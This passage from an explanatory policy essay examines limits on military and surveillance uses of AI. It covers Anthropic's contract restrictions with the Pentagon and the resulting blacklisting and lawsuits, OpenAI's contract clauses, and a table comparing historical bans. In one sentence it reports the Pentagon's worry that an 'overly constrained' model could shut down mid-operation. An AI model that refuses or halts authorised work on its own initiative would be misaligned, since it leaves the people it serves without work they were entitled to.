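An agreement of November 2026 appeared to go further. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would cover ordinary weapons too. But no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

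Officials had put much smaller matters in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what the leaders agreed at their previous summit in September. It includes a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta, but nothing on human control of weapons. Bessent's words could also fit almost any existing system. The sailor who sets the firing criteria for a Phalanx gun is involved in the decision to fire, even if the gun later fires automatically.

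### When the supplier sets the limit

Companies can draw lines of their own by refusing to supply a tool for some uses. Google did so in June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It withdrew the promise in February 2025.

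Anthropic has kept two of its limits on how the American government can use its AI model, Claude, with serious consequences for the company. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

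Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different kind of reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law had not caught up, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant and AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that today's AI is too unreliable for them. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so this second limit could move as the technology improves.

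The department threatened to blacklist Anthropic and to use an emergency production law to force it to supply Claude without the limits. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority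 accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

In San Francisco, neither side disputed that the limits existed only in the contract, which is hard to reconcile with that concern. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

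Even a complete victory would not keep AI out of the uses Anthropic refused. In February Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military work (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. By 1 May eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to supply the classified networks for "lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

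OpenAI says it has the same two red lines, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. Its contract, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit depends heavily on Pentagon policy, which regulates autonomous weapons without forbidding them. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about domestic surveillance "misleading at best". OpenAI then added a clause on 2 March that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data the government has bought.

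OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's, but OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach because it runs its models in its own cloud deployment, with its own safety checks and some of its engineers involved. The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Lacking one would be an obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose a target before launch.

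### Testing the possible causes

The table compares eight of these lines on six features that might explain success. "Early" means the rule came before wide use, and "reciprocal interest" means rivals gain from each other's restraint. The cases are few and hand-picked, and several entries are debatable, so the comparison can only suggest causes.

| Bright line | Result so far | Early? | Breach easy to see? | Few users? | Weak demand? | Outside enforcer? | Reciprocal interest? |
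|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph evidence in court | Mostly held since 1923 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Polygraph tests by employers | Held since 1988 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| San Francisco's face search ban | In force in 2024, with evasions | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| New Orleans's face search ban | Partly repealed in 2022 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
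| EU ban on live face search | Too early to judge | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Blinding lasers | Held since 1995 | Yes | If use is widespread | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No known breach since 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's military limits | Kept, but the customer left | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Early timing doesn't explain the results by itself. Congress restricted employers' use of polygraphs after millions of tests, and the restriction held. Anthropic had its limits in place from the start and lost the customer. Having few users to restrain doesn't seem to be enough either, since New Orleans had only one police force to control. Weak demand and reciprocal interest fit the laser ban well, but neither helped keep polygraphs out of court.

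A serious breach would be hard to hide for all three lines that have clearly held. A lawyer has to offer polygraph evidence in open court, a job applicant knows about the test, and hospitals would notice large numbers of blinded soldiers. Hidden breaches should make a line look more successful than it is, so this bias would favor lines that are easy to breach secretly and can't have produced the pattern. Somebody also has to be able to respond to a breach. Judges and the Labor Department do this for polygraphs, and the threat of retaliation may serve the same purpose for lasers.

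Choosing different cases could weaken the pattern. Anti-personnel mines leave visible victims, and most of the world's states joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave it because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. They withdrew openly and lawfully, giving the six months' notice that the treaty requires, and regained the right to lay mines.
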